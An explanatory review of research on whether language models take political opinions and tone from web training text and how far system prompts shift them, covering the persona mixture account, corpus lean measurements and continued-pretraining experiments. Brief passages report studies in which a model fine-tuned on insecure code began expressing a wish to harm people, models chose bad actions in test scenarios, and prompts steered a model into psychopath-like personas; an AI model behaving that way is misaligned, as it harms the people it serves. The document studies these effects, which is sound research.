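# Do language models inherit opinions and tone from web text, and can system prompts override them?

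## How a language model comes to have opinions, and what a system prompt is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models. Their developers train them largely on text from the web, which includes encyclopedia articles and news reports as well as opinion columns, product reviews and forum arguments. Much of that text is opinionated, and some of it is hostile. The chatbots also tend to favour one side when people ask them about taxes or immigration, and they have a recognisable tone.

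Whether a model's opinions come from web text is a separate question from whether a chatbot's operator can override them with a written instruction. An opinion found throughout the training text might still change in response to one sentence of instruction, and one that comes from a brief, late stage of training might be hard to change.

"Opinion" here means a consistent tendency in a model's answers. A model that endorses a rent cap in 80 of 100 differently worded trials has an opinion on rent caps, whether or not it believes anything. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a reason to leave belief out of the definition. A model that has learned from people with incompatible beliefs need not, as a whole, hold any belief about a given proposition. Andreas attributes beliefs to the particular writers whose text the model is continuing.

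### The stages that produce a chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. Developers collect an enormous body of text, the corpus, and adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. The result is a base model, which only continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, depending on what sort of page the text resembles. *The Persona Selection Model*, by the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), reports that finished products can still do this. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a chat, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file.

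Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant replies well. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a second model that learns to score answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the compared pairs. Web writers supply opinions to the model, and whoever wrote the example conversations or judged the answers may supply them too.

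Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* how much data they used at each stage of training a small research model with 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained it on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on another 50 billion from longer, better documents, a phase often called midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning used 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and preference training used 270,000 pairs of answers. The example conversations made up less than 1% of the text. The amount of data is a poor guide to its effect on the model, though, because post-training uses the same conversational format as users do later.

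### What a system prompt is

A system prompt is text that the operator (the company or developer who runs the chatbot) places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company puts one at the start of every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, but updates to these prompts do not apply to requests that developers send through the programming interface. A researcher who tests Claude through that interface may therefore be testing it without the text that app users get.

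A system prompt does not change the model itself. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses π_θ(y | x, c) for the probability of a response y, given the user's question x and the system prompt c, for a model with weights θ. Training changes θ, while writing a system prompt changes c, so once the operator deletes the prompt, the next conversation starts from the old default. The model's inferences from the prompt occur in the network's temporary activity, "without changing model weights", in the words of *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023).

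The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an example on his blog from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. In it, Anthropic tells the model that the company suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. This happened after Claude's training data ends, so the weights contain nothing about it and Claude knows of it "only from this notice". Anthropic also asks Claude to describe the controls fairly and without personal opinions, a request that isn't in the weights either.

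The system prompt and the user's message are parts of the same input, with the system prompt first. When Anthropic added system prompts to Claude 2.1, Willison (2023) noted that the system prompt was just the text before the marker that opens the user's first turn. Anthropic promised that the model would follow instructions in that position more closely. The two kinds of text thus differ mostly in how much authority developers train the model to give them. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a documentation page for developers, Claude treats a user message as coming from the end user and a system message as coming from the operator, and follows the system message if they conflict. OpenAI similarly ranks its own rules above instructions from developers and users. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), tone and point of view are defaults that developers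 and users may change. Objectivity is also a default, but only an explicit instruction may override it.

Many experiments put their cue in the user's message, so their results apply to system prompts only by extension. An operator's instruction in the system prompt may well have a stronger effect. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) put its persona prompts (instructions to answer as a certain kind of person) in the system message if the model had one, and at the top of the ordinary prompt if it did not.

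### Why prediction preserves disagreement

In pretraining, developers minimise one quantity, a penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂, … are the tokens of a document and θ denotes the model's weights. The sum covers every position in the document, and training averages it over the corpus.

Suppose many documents open with the same sentence about a tax, and 70% of them go on to support the tax while 30% oppose it. If the model gives support a probability p, its average penalty at that point is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives a minimum at p = 0.7, where the penalty is 0.61 in natural logarithms. A model that put 99% on support would have an average penalty of 1.39, more than double, because its penalty on each opposing document would be so large. In general, the expected penalty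 is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. It equals the entropy of the real continuations, which the model's weights cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real and predicted probabilities, which is zero only when the two match.

So the loss favours a model that reproduces the views in the text in proportion over one that adopts only the majority view. Actual training only approximates this optimum. The proportions are of documents rather than people, so someone who posts fifty times counts fifty times. A model that assigns probability to several views can still appear to hold a single opinion. For example, a chatbot that always gave its most likely continuation would support the tax every time.

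### The model as a mixture of authors

A language model starts from corpus-wide averages, then adjusts its predictions using clues about the author in the opening of a document. Andreas demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the rest assert everything in both sets, including contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fitted the first set of beliefs, 33% fitted the second, and 36% could only have come from the third group. A linear readout of the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's initial state to the average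 for one of the two coherent groups, the network produced that group's propositions 89% of the time.

Experiments on real text give similar results, at least for simple attitudes. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, matching the hidden ratings 92% of the time. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding that unit's value high or low.

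One can write the idea as an equation:

p(text | context) = Σ over author types of p(type | context) × p(text | type, context)

The factor p(type | context) is the share of probability that each type of author has, given the words so far. The other factor is the probability that an author of that type would write a given next word. When a cue appears, Bayes' rule multiplies each type's share by the probability that such an author would produce the cue, then rescales the shares to add up to one. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) had used the same reasoning to explain how models pick up a task from a few examples. To predict a long coherent document, a model has to infer the hidden concept that runs through it, and it can do the same with the examples in a prompt.

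This is an idealisation. The equation always holds as a statement about probability, since one can always sort authors into types and sum over them. It becomes a claim about real models only if we also assume that the network does something like this inference, and that a prompt changes each type's share but not what that type would write. Andreas calls the picture a simplification. Real corpora include machine-generated text and text that nobody wrote to convey anything in particular, and the models Andreas examined sometimes contradicted themselves within a sentence or two, as no coherent author would.

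In an invented example, 70% of authors are left-leaning and 30% are right-leaning, and 80% of the left-leaning authors and 20% of the right-leaning authors endorse a proposal. If the prompt gives no clue about the author, the model generates an endorsement with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Adding a phrase that is nine times as likely to come from a right-leaning author changes the odds of a right-leaning author from 3:7 to 27:7, which raises the probability from 30% to about 79%. The probability of an endorsement then falls to 0.206 × 0.8 + 0.794 × 0.2, or about 32%, even though the network's weights haven't changed.

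### What the mixture predicts

If this is how models work, a prompt that clearly identifies its author should shift opinions a great deal, and a weak cue should barely shift them. In the example, a phrase that right-leaning authors are only 1.2 times more likely to use lowers endorsement from 62% to 60%. The size of the shift depends on how much the cue reveals about the author, not how forcefully it is worded. The effects of independent cues multiply, so several weak cues can shift opinions as much as one plain statement.

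Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. The log odds of a persona after the prompt equal the log odds before it plus the log of the likelihood ratio. As evidence accumulates, the persona's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which changes little at first, rises sharply near even odds and then levels off. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small assistant model from Meta, up to 128 sample exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would. Its answers to new questions followed the S-shape. Their fitted equation, which gives each new example somewhat less weight than the one before, predicted held-out behaviour with a correlation of 0.98 across five personas. They had chosen personas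 they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the correlation supports the shape of the curve but doesn't measure how often such conversions happen.

A direct instruction can be a weaker cue than one would expect. In *PICLe*, Choi and Li (2024) tried to make Llama-2, a 2023 model, answer in line with each of 99 personas, a task on which guessing would score about 50%. They put all their cues in the user's prompt.

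| What the prompt contained | Answers that fitted the persona |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 65.5% |
| An instruction to assume the named persona | 53.9% |
| The instruction plus a one-sentence description | 74.9% |
| Three examples, chosen at random | 79.7% |
| Three examples, chosen for their likelihood ratio | 88.1% |

The method in the last row applied the mixture account directly. Choi and Li picked statements that a model tuned to the persona found probable and the original model found improbable. This worked better than picking statements at random, which supports the account. The failure of the bare instruction is harder to explain. The persona's name alone may have been poor evidence of how such a person answers. Llama-2 was also weak at following instructions by present standards, and the methods may rank differently on newer models.

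The account also implies that a prompt can only select among voices already in the training text. In the invented example, no cue can push endorsement below 20% or above 80%, because those are the rates of the only two types the model has learned. In practice, the limit is less strict than the equation implies. A prompt can also supply facts, as the notice about export controls does, and a long one could spell out an unfamiliar creed point by point, which the model would assemble from attitudes it has already learned.

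### The assistant as a selected persona

Everything so far describes a base model with a prompt. People mostly talk to post-trained assistants, which speak in one fairly steady voice even though they learned from many authors. Marks and colleagues explain this with what they call the persona selection model, an idea they credit to Andreas and several others. In their account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate the people and characters in its corpus, including forum users, with their goals, manners and dispositions. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character.

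*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona. According to the same paper, if post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant's values come from whatever those fragments contain, including some values that its developers never intended.

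*The persona selection model*, in the version on the forum site GreaterWrong, states the account in terms of probability. Pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas. Each post-training example is then evidence about which persona the Assistant is. It raises the probability of characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so text in a conversation, including a system prompt, continues to shift it. This is the same mixture equation as before, and post-training sets the starting shares.

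This view can explain some odd experimental results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code on otherwise ordinary programming tasks, and it began to express a wish to harm people. This broad change did not appear when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, even though the code was the same. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by what each case implies about the character of whoever wrote the code. Someone who slips flaws into a customer's program unasked is probably malicious, while someone who writes them on request is only doing the job.

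Later work tests this account in other ways. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, which contain no direct evidence about the Assistant, and found that the Assistant could still pick up the characters' traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studied directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. Adding directions extracted early in pretraining to the post-trained model's activity still changed its behaviour. This is good evidence that assistants reuse mechanisms from pretraining, but it doesn't show how strongly a trait appears by default, because post-training can strengthen or weaken those mechanisms. None of these experiments tested political stance.

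### A default that instructions only partly shift

The rival prediction is that training gives a model a default that instructions can only partly change. Many observers would call this common sense, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is compatible with it. The company reports that its system prompt can make "a substantial difference" to political answers but is "not a foolproof method", and it also rewards even-handed traits during training.

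Under the mixture account, a default can be hard to override if post-training concentrates nearly all the probability on one kind of persona. In the invented example, training might cut the right-leaning share from 30% to 1%.

| How many times likelier the cue is from right-leaning authors | Endorsement, right-leaning share starting at 30% | Endorsement, right-leaning share starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
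| No cue | 62% | 79% |
| 9 | 32% | 75% |
| 100 | 21% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 21% |

The cue that reversed the majority before now moves it by four points, but a strong enough cue still reverses it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* describes this kind of case, where a persona that hardly shows under the default prompt may appear strongly once the system prompt specifies it.

Training could also change what every persona writes, which the mixture leaves out. If post-training raised the right-leaning persona's own rate of endorsing the proposal from 20% to 45%, no cue, however strong, would take the model below 45%. The model would sound conservative but keep some of the Assistant's leanings. Marks and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of spillover. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin to decide whether to assign a task the model tends to prefer or one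 it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the user's words. In one such text, it wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The bias held across 50 variants, while the base model typically stayed near even. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in all of the model's output, perhaps in every persona. They are unsure how complete their account is and whether it will hold as post-training grows.

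A result from Tice and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell these possibilities apart. They gave two models identical post-training and the same system prompt, which was meant to bring out a helpful and harmless assistant. The only difference was that about 1% of one model's pretraining text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well. In scenarios with a good and a bad course of action, that model chose the bad one 9% of the time, and the other model chose it 34% of the time. The effect of pretraining persisted despite the prompt, which favours the idea of a lasting default (later training meets a related resistance). But a moderate cue would also leave a gap if the two models began with different starting shares. To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to strengthen the cue gradually and see whether the model's answers stop changing before they match those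 of the people it is supposed to imitate.

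## What political opinion the training text contains

A model trained to predict text tends to reproduce the views in that text in proportion to how often they appear. Researchers can measure those proportions only in corpora they can read. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) noted in *Dolma* that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, not even its size or sources. The Dolma corpus follows common practice as far as outsiders know it, but nobody outside the large companies can check how closely it resembles those companies' data.

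### How forum text gets into a corpus

Most forum text in training data comes from general web crawls. Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion pages, includes discussion threads and the comments under articles. Some developers add a separate collection of Reddit posts. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus behind its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Users' votes therefore helped decide which pages went in, but the corpus did not consist of their own comments. In 2024 Reddit agreed to license its posts to Google and OpenAI. The public record doesn't show how much of those companies' training text now comes from Reddit.

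In Dolma, an open corpus, Reddit supplies 89 billion of the 3,059 billion tokens, or 2.9%. That is about twenty times as much as Wikipedia and Wikibooks together, but pages from Common Crawl make up 81%. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and format, using small classifiers trained to imitate a large language model's judgements. On pages where the large model was confident of the format, the small one agreed with it 92% of the time. Comment sections made up 8.3% of the text. This figure includes discussion forums, because the models could not reliably tell them from comment sections, but excludes question-and-answer sites such as Quora.

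If Dolma's web pages have a similar make-up, forums and comments, including Reddit, account for a little under a tenth of that corpus. Personal blogs are a much larger share of the crawl, at 22.9%.

### What quality filters do to the mix

Developers usually score the documents they collect with a quality filter and train only on the highest-scoring ones. Wettig and colleagues compared two widely used filters, using each to select about 29 billion tokens from the same 200 billion. One, from the FineWeb-Edu corpus, predicts how educational a language model would rate a page. The other, from a project called DCLM, gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

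| Share of tokens | Cleaned crawl | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Editorials, essays and similar nonfiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Politics as a topic, in any format | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |

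The first filter nearly halves the forum text and the second raises it by half, so of two developers who start from the same crawl, one can end up with almost three times as much forum text as the other. Neither filter tests for political opinion, yet the DCLM filter increases the share of political text by more than half. Soldaini and colleagues use the term "quality filter" but concede that it describes the outcome poorly, because such filters, including their own, select text by "inherently ideological" criteria. These figures measure only the amount of political text, which a filter could double without changing the balance of opinion.

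### How much of the text leans left or right

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured that balance most directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using three open models whose training data do not overlap. For OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, they sampled four stages: the pretraining corpus (a version of Dolma), the more selective midtraining corpus (Dolmino), the supervised fine-tuning data and the preference data. For Pythia, they sampled the pretraining corpus, the Pile. For Falcon 2, they sampled RefinedWeb, a filtered crawl, but not the Reddit and Hacker News data that the model also trained on.

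They drew documents uniformly at random, left out datasets of computer code, and had a language model label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Two separate draws from Dolma, of 100,000 and 200,000 documents, gave almost the same result (4.1% and 4.3% left, 1.5% and 1.6% right), so the luck of the draw matters little here. The 2025 version of the study gives these counts:

| Dataset | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
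|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (OLMo 2, pretraining) | 299,915 | 12,790 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
| Dolmino (OLMo 2, midtraining) | 200,000 | 10,537 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 200,000 | 6,089 | 2,676 | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 200,000 | 7,807 | 3,060 | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning data (OLMo 2) | 193,447 | 2,863 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Preference data (OLMo 2) | 313,609 | 5,792 | 920 | 6.3 |

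In 2026 Ceron and colleagues revised the study, replacing OLMo 2 with OLMo 3 and the original Llama classifier with two newer ones, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Left-leaning documents still outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the ratio now ranges from 1.66 to about 6.3 to one. Documents that lean left or right make up about 5.4% of the pretraining samples and 2.5% of the post-training samples.

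Most of the remaining documents are not political. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest clusters included casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. A cluster on government and elections contained 658 documents, about 2%.

Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also tend to come from different sources. Among the most common sources in Dolma, established news outlets, led by The Guardian and HuffPost, supply 11% of the left-leaning documents and 7% of the right-leaning ones. Blogs supply 12% of the left-leaning documents and 17% of the right-leaning ones. The difference in news sources is larger in Dolmino, which is more selective. News outlets there supply 14% of left-leaning documents but only 1% of right-leaning ones, and the right-leaning text comes almost entirely from blogs, along with sites such as Conservapedia. A filter that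 selects edited prose over personal writing may therefore remove more from one side than the other, even if it has no political rule. It may also change which conservative writers a model learns from.

### How far to trust the counts

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on US news articles from 2019 that human experts had graded for slant. The original Llama classifier correctly identified 66% of the left-leaning articles and 66% of the right-leaning ones, but it labelled 14.1% of neutral articles left and 5.5% right. On a corpus of only neutral news articles, it would therefore have labelled 2.6 documents left-leaning for every one it labelled right-leaning, close to its ratio for the four corpora of web text. Most web pages are easier to recognise as neutral than news articles are, so these errors can't explain the whole result, but they make the 2025 ratios for pretraining text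 hard to rely on.

The newer classifiers err in the other direction. Qwen3.5 alone found 51% of the left-leaning articles and 73% of the right-leaning ones. Its published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 1.2 test articles left-leaning for each one it labelled right-leaning, while the human graders' ratio was 1.8. Gemma 4 had a similar imbalance. Using both models catches more political documents, because a document counts as political if either model gives it a lean, but the revised ratios may still understate the left-leaning majority.

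The wording of the prompt also matters. The prompt defines left and right by the American parties and lists typical vocabulary for each, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax", which is the tax's legal name, for the left.

A check based on news outlets depends less on a model's judgement. Ceron and colleagues matched web addresses to 94 popular American outlets, each labelled by the slant of its human-graded articles. In the three corpora with usable addresses, 80% to 86% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. However, 74 of the 94 outlets lean left. When the 2025 version weighted the outlets to correct for this, the left-leaning share fell to between 59% and 65%, or about 1.5 to 1.9 documents to one. The uncorrected share describes the text a model trains on, while the corrected share shows how far the crawl favours left-leaning outlets beyond their greater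 number. Left-leaning outlets supply most of the matched documents by both measures, but a ratio of around two to one in pretraining text is easier to defend than one of ten to one.

### Stances on particular policies

A single left-right label hides what the documents argue for. Ceron and colleagues therefore had a language model judge whether each left- or right-leaning document supports or opposes eight broad policies. The score for a corpus is

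S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

so +1 means that every document with a stance supports the policy and −1 that every one opposes it. Their counts for the OLMo 2 data and the Pile give the following scores.

| Policy | Dolma | The Pile | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.54 | +0.89 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | +0.58 | +0.51 | +0.85 |
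| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.17 | +0.59 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.36 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.52 | −0.47 | −0.55 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.56 | −0.47 | −0.78 |

All eight scores fall on the side that Ceron and colleagues code as left, but the margins vary widely. In the Pile, 459 documents support restricting migration and 533 oppose it, while 1,061 support environmental protection and 313 oppose it.

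These labels are also uncertain. On 200 documents with human labels, the classifier Qwen3.6 had an average precision of 0.77, and 0.69 for law and order. For some policies, fewer than 30 of the 200 documents took a side. One score also changed sign between versions. In the 2025 version, the pretraining documents leaned against an open foreign policy, but the counts above, made with a new classifier and prompt, show 859 Dolma documents for it and 534 against.

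### Whether the models share these stances

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. They worded each statement six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, and presented each wording under 12 instructions. Sampling 30 answers to each combination gave them 2,160 answers per statement. A model's score is the share of its answers that agree minus the share that disagree, and consistent answers get more weight when the scores are averaged by policy.

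The models mostly take the same side as their training documents. In the revised study, the correlation between a model's eight policy scores and those of its training data averages r = 0.88, though it is not statistically significant for Pythia. In the 2025 version, the correlation for OLMo 2 changes little between training stages. The base model correlates at 0.88 with Dolma and 0.91 with Dolmino, and the model after preference training correlates at 0.93 with the preference data. The base model already leans the same way as the models trained from it on nearly every policy, but it answers much less consistently. That inconsistency is to be expected from a model that still reproduces several kinds of author, although Ceron and colleagues attribute it to base models being erratic in general.

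They read this pattern as a sign that pretraining sets the direction of a model's politics, but concede that they cannot separate the effects of the training stages. The post-training data contain less political text, but that text leans further left. In the revision, the fine-tuning data contained significantly stronger stances than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and the preference data on three. Because the text at every stage leans the same way, correlations cannot show which stage caused the model's lean, so the effect of post-training needs separate evidence.

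### How much a correlation of 0.88 can show

Each correlation is based on eight points, so by the standard approximation an r of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.98. With intervals this wide, the differences between OLMo's stages are too small to interpret. Pearson's r also doesn't measure the size of the scores, so a model whose opinions were all twice as strong as those in its corpus would still correlate with it perfectly.

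A more serious problem is that the policies are not independent. The left supports four of them as worded and opposes the other four. If a model leaned left by the same amount on all eight, regardless of how strongly its corpus leaned on each, its scores would correlate at 0.93 with those for Dolma in the table and at 0.90 with those for the Pile. The observed average correlation is no higher. The result is therefore good evidence that the text and the models both lean left, but little evidence that models have picked up the corpus's opinions on individual issues.

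A high correlation between a model and its training corpus also doesn't show that the model's opinions came from that corpus in particular. In the revised study, the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997 despite their different filters. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, the model's correlation with the second must lie between 0.71 and 0.98. A model would therefore correlate about as well with a corpus it was not trained on.

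Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) come close to a direct test in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*. They took 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion and voting rights, and used surveys in which political scientists had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each case. They asked eight post-trained models to choose between two positions on each case, 30 times per model. They then searched five open corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and had Llama-3-70B rate, from 1 to 5, how far each document supported the Court's decision. This left 57 to 2,005 documents per case in Dolma.

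The political opinions of two versions of OLMo, which were trained on Dolma, correlated with those in Dolma at 0.63 and 0.57. These figures are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they deserve more weight because 32 specific disputes leave more room for a model and a corpus to differ. However, OLMo also correlated significantly with two other corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR, as did GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are undisclosed. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the corpora closest to its own training data. Xu and colleagues suspect that its training text in other languages expresses different political views. State-controlled media can supply part of such text.

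Nearly all language models draw on the same web crawl, so it is hard to find one that was trained on none of the pages in a given English web corpus. GPT-4o, for example, may well have trained on many of the pages in Dolma. The correlations therefore support a link between models and English web text in general, but they can't show that one developer's choice of documents gave its model different politics from a competitor's.

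The survey helps test another explanation, that models simply reflect public opinion. Most of the eight models did not correlate significantly with the respondents, either as a whole or split into Democrats and Republicans. In a statistical test, GPT-4o and both versions of OLMo were significantly closer to Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than to any group of respondents. Llama-3-70B's correlation with RedPajama (0.53) was not significantly different from its correlation with Democratic respondents (0.48). People who write on the web are not a representative sample of the public, and on these cases most of the models are closer to web text than to public opinion.

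This evidence is partly circular because language models also rated the documents. Random errors in the ratings would weaken a correlation, but rating ambiguous documents in line with the rating model's own opinions would strengthen it for any model with similar opinions. Xu and colleagues used Llama-3-70B both to rate the documents and as one of the eight models tested. Its ratings correlated with a human annotator's at 0.68, compared with 0.76 between two humans on a smaller set, so its own leanings can't account for everything in the ratings. Xu and colleagues also found no link with OLMo's post-training data, but only 15 of the 32 cases appeared in the fine-tuning data and ten in the preference data.

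### Where the studies disagree

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines C4, an older web corpus used to train Google's T5 and PaLM. To reduce the effect of any single judge's bias, the study had language models rate documents on 15 topics while playing people of different political persuasions. It found strong progressive leanings on social questions such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion. The study also fine-tuned models to test for a causal effect, which correlations cannot establish, and concluded that a corpus's bias can carry over into a model's answers.

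OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports that 73% of topics have a left-leaning bias. It gives correlations with C4 of 0.56 for Llama-3.2-3B (significant) and 0.40 for Gemma-3-4B (not significant). Both are again well below 0.88, and there are more topics on which results could differ.

Unlike Ceron and colleagues, the C4 study found economic topics fairly balanced. According to OwnYourAI, its text on the free market leaned right and was supportive. In Ceron and colleagues' Dolma sample, documents opposing free-market policy outnumber those supporting it by three to one. The corpora differ, but how each study selected documents may matter more. Ceron and colleagues scored only documents already labelled left or right, most of them left. An article that praises competition or deregulation without sounding partisan could have been labelled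 neutral and left out, while a study that selects documents by topic would include it. Web text leans progressive on social issues under both methods, but its lean on economic policy may depend on which documents a study counts as political.

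## Experiments that change the training text

The correlations that Ceron and colleagues found could have a common cause. The people who write edited web pages may share the politics of the people who supply the post-training data, so a model's opinions could match its pretraining corpus even if they all came from post-training.

An experimenter can rule this out by changing the text and keeping everything else the same. Suppose two copies of a model start with identical weights and go through identical training, except that one learns from documents D and the other from documents D′. If s is the score on a political test, the effect of the change is

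s(model trained on D′) − s(model trained on D)

If a flaw in the test adds the same amount to both models' scores, subtracting one score from the other removes its effect. Outsiders can't make this comparison for a commercial model such as GPT-4o because they don't have a second version of it trained on different text.

Researchers have used two designs. In continued pretraining, they train an existing model further on new documents. This takes relatively little computing, but the new text comes last in training, and the latest text probably has more influence than earlier text. Training a model from scratch avoids this problem but takes much more computing. Each model that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, equivalent to running a single chip for more than two years.

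### Partisan news and Reddit posts

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models from 2019. GPT-2 continues a text, as later chatbots do, while RoBERTa fills in missing words. They built six corpora of roughly equal size, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sets from both news outlets and Reddit. The news labels came from AllSides, which rates outlets by political slant, and the Reddit labels came from published lists of partisan forums. The centrist Reddit text came from forums that are not about politics. They also removed whatever a classifier flagged as hate speech, so the results concern partisan rather than abusive text.

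Feng and colleagues measured the models' politics with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right). RoBERTa can't answer in sentences, so they showed it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and added up the probabilities it gave to words such as "support" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a short reply to each statement, and a separate program judged whether the reply agreed. The program was right 97% of the time on replies with a clear stance.

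The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were further trained on. The most striking shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score moved six points on a 20-point scale, from 2.97 to −3.03, after further training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small, and Feng and colleagues concluded that a model's existing leanings are hard to change this way.

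Training on Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. News had the larger effect on the economic score, changing it by 0.90 points compared with 0.61 for Reddit. Feng and colleagues suggest that this is because Reddit users argue more about cultural issues, while news outlets often cover the economy. The Reddit average of 1.60 is odd because, if one of the three Reddit corpora moved the score by six points, the average size of the three shifts must be at least 2.0. The published figure may be a net average, in which shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. If so, it is a poor measure of how strongly Reddit text affects a model.

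Feng and colleagues also split each corpus at January 20, 2017, the day Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the two halves. In most cases, the model trained on the later text was further from the centre, though there were exceptions on economic questions. For example, RoBERTa ended up further left economically after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from the Trump years than after training on earlier ones. They tentatively attribute this to anti-establishment feeling on the right.

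In a follow-up, Feng and colleagues tried to make RoBERTa more extreme by training it on more partisan text and with more passes over that text. The economic scores stayed near zero, and the social scores moved somewhat but stayed far from 10 or −10. One reason to expect this is that the model is trained to predict the text, so once it reproduces the mix of views on a forum, more posts from the same members don't push it further. Text from a more extreme source might still push it further, and Feng and colleagues warn that others might succeed in building a more extreme model.

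The politics of the training text also affected hate speech detection, a task in which the models weren't asked for an opinion. Feng and colleagues trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa for this task, using the same labelled examples for each. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 90.2 on hate speech against LGBTQ people, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.4. For hate speech against white people, the two Reddit versions scored 85.1 (left) and 86.9 (right). These gaps are small, but they can't come from quirks of the political questionnaire.

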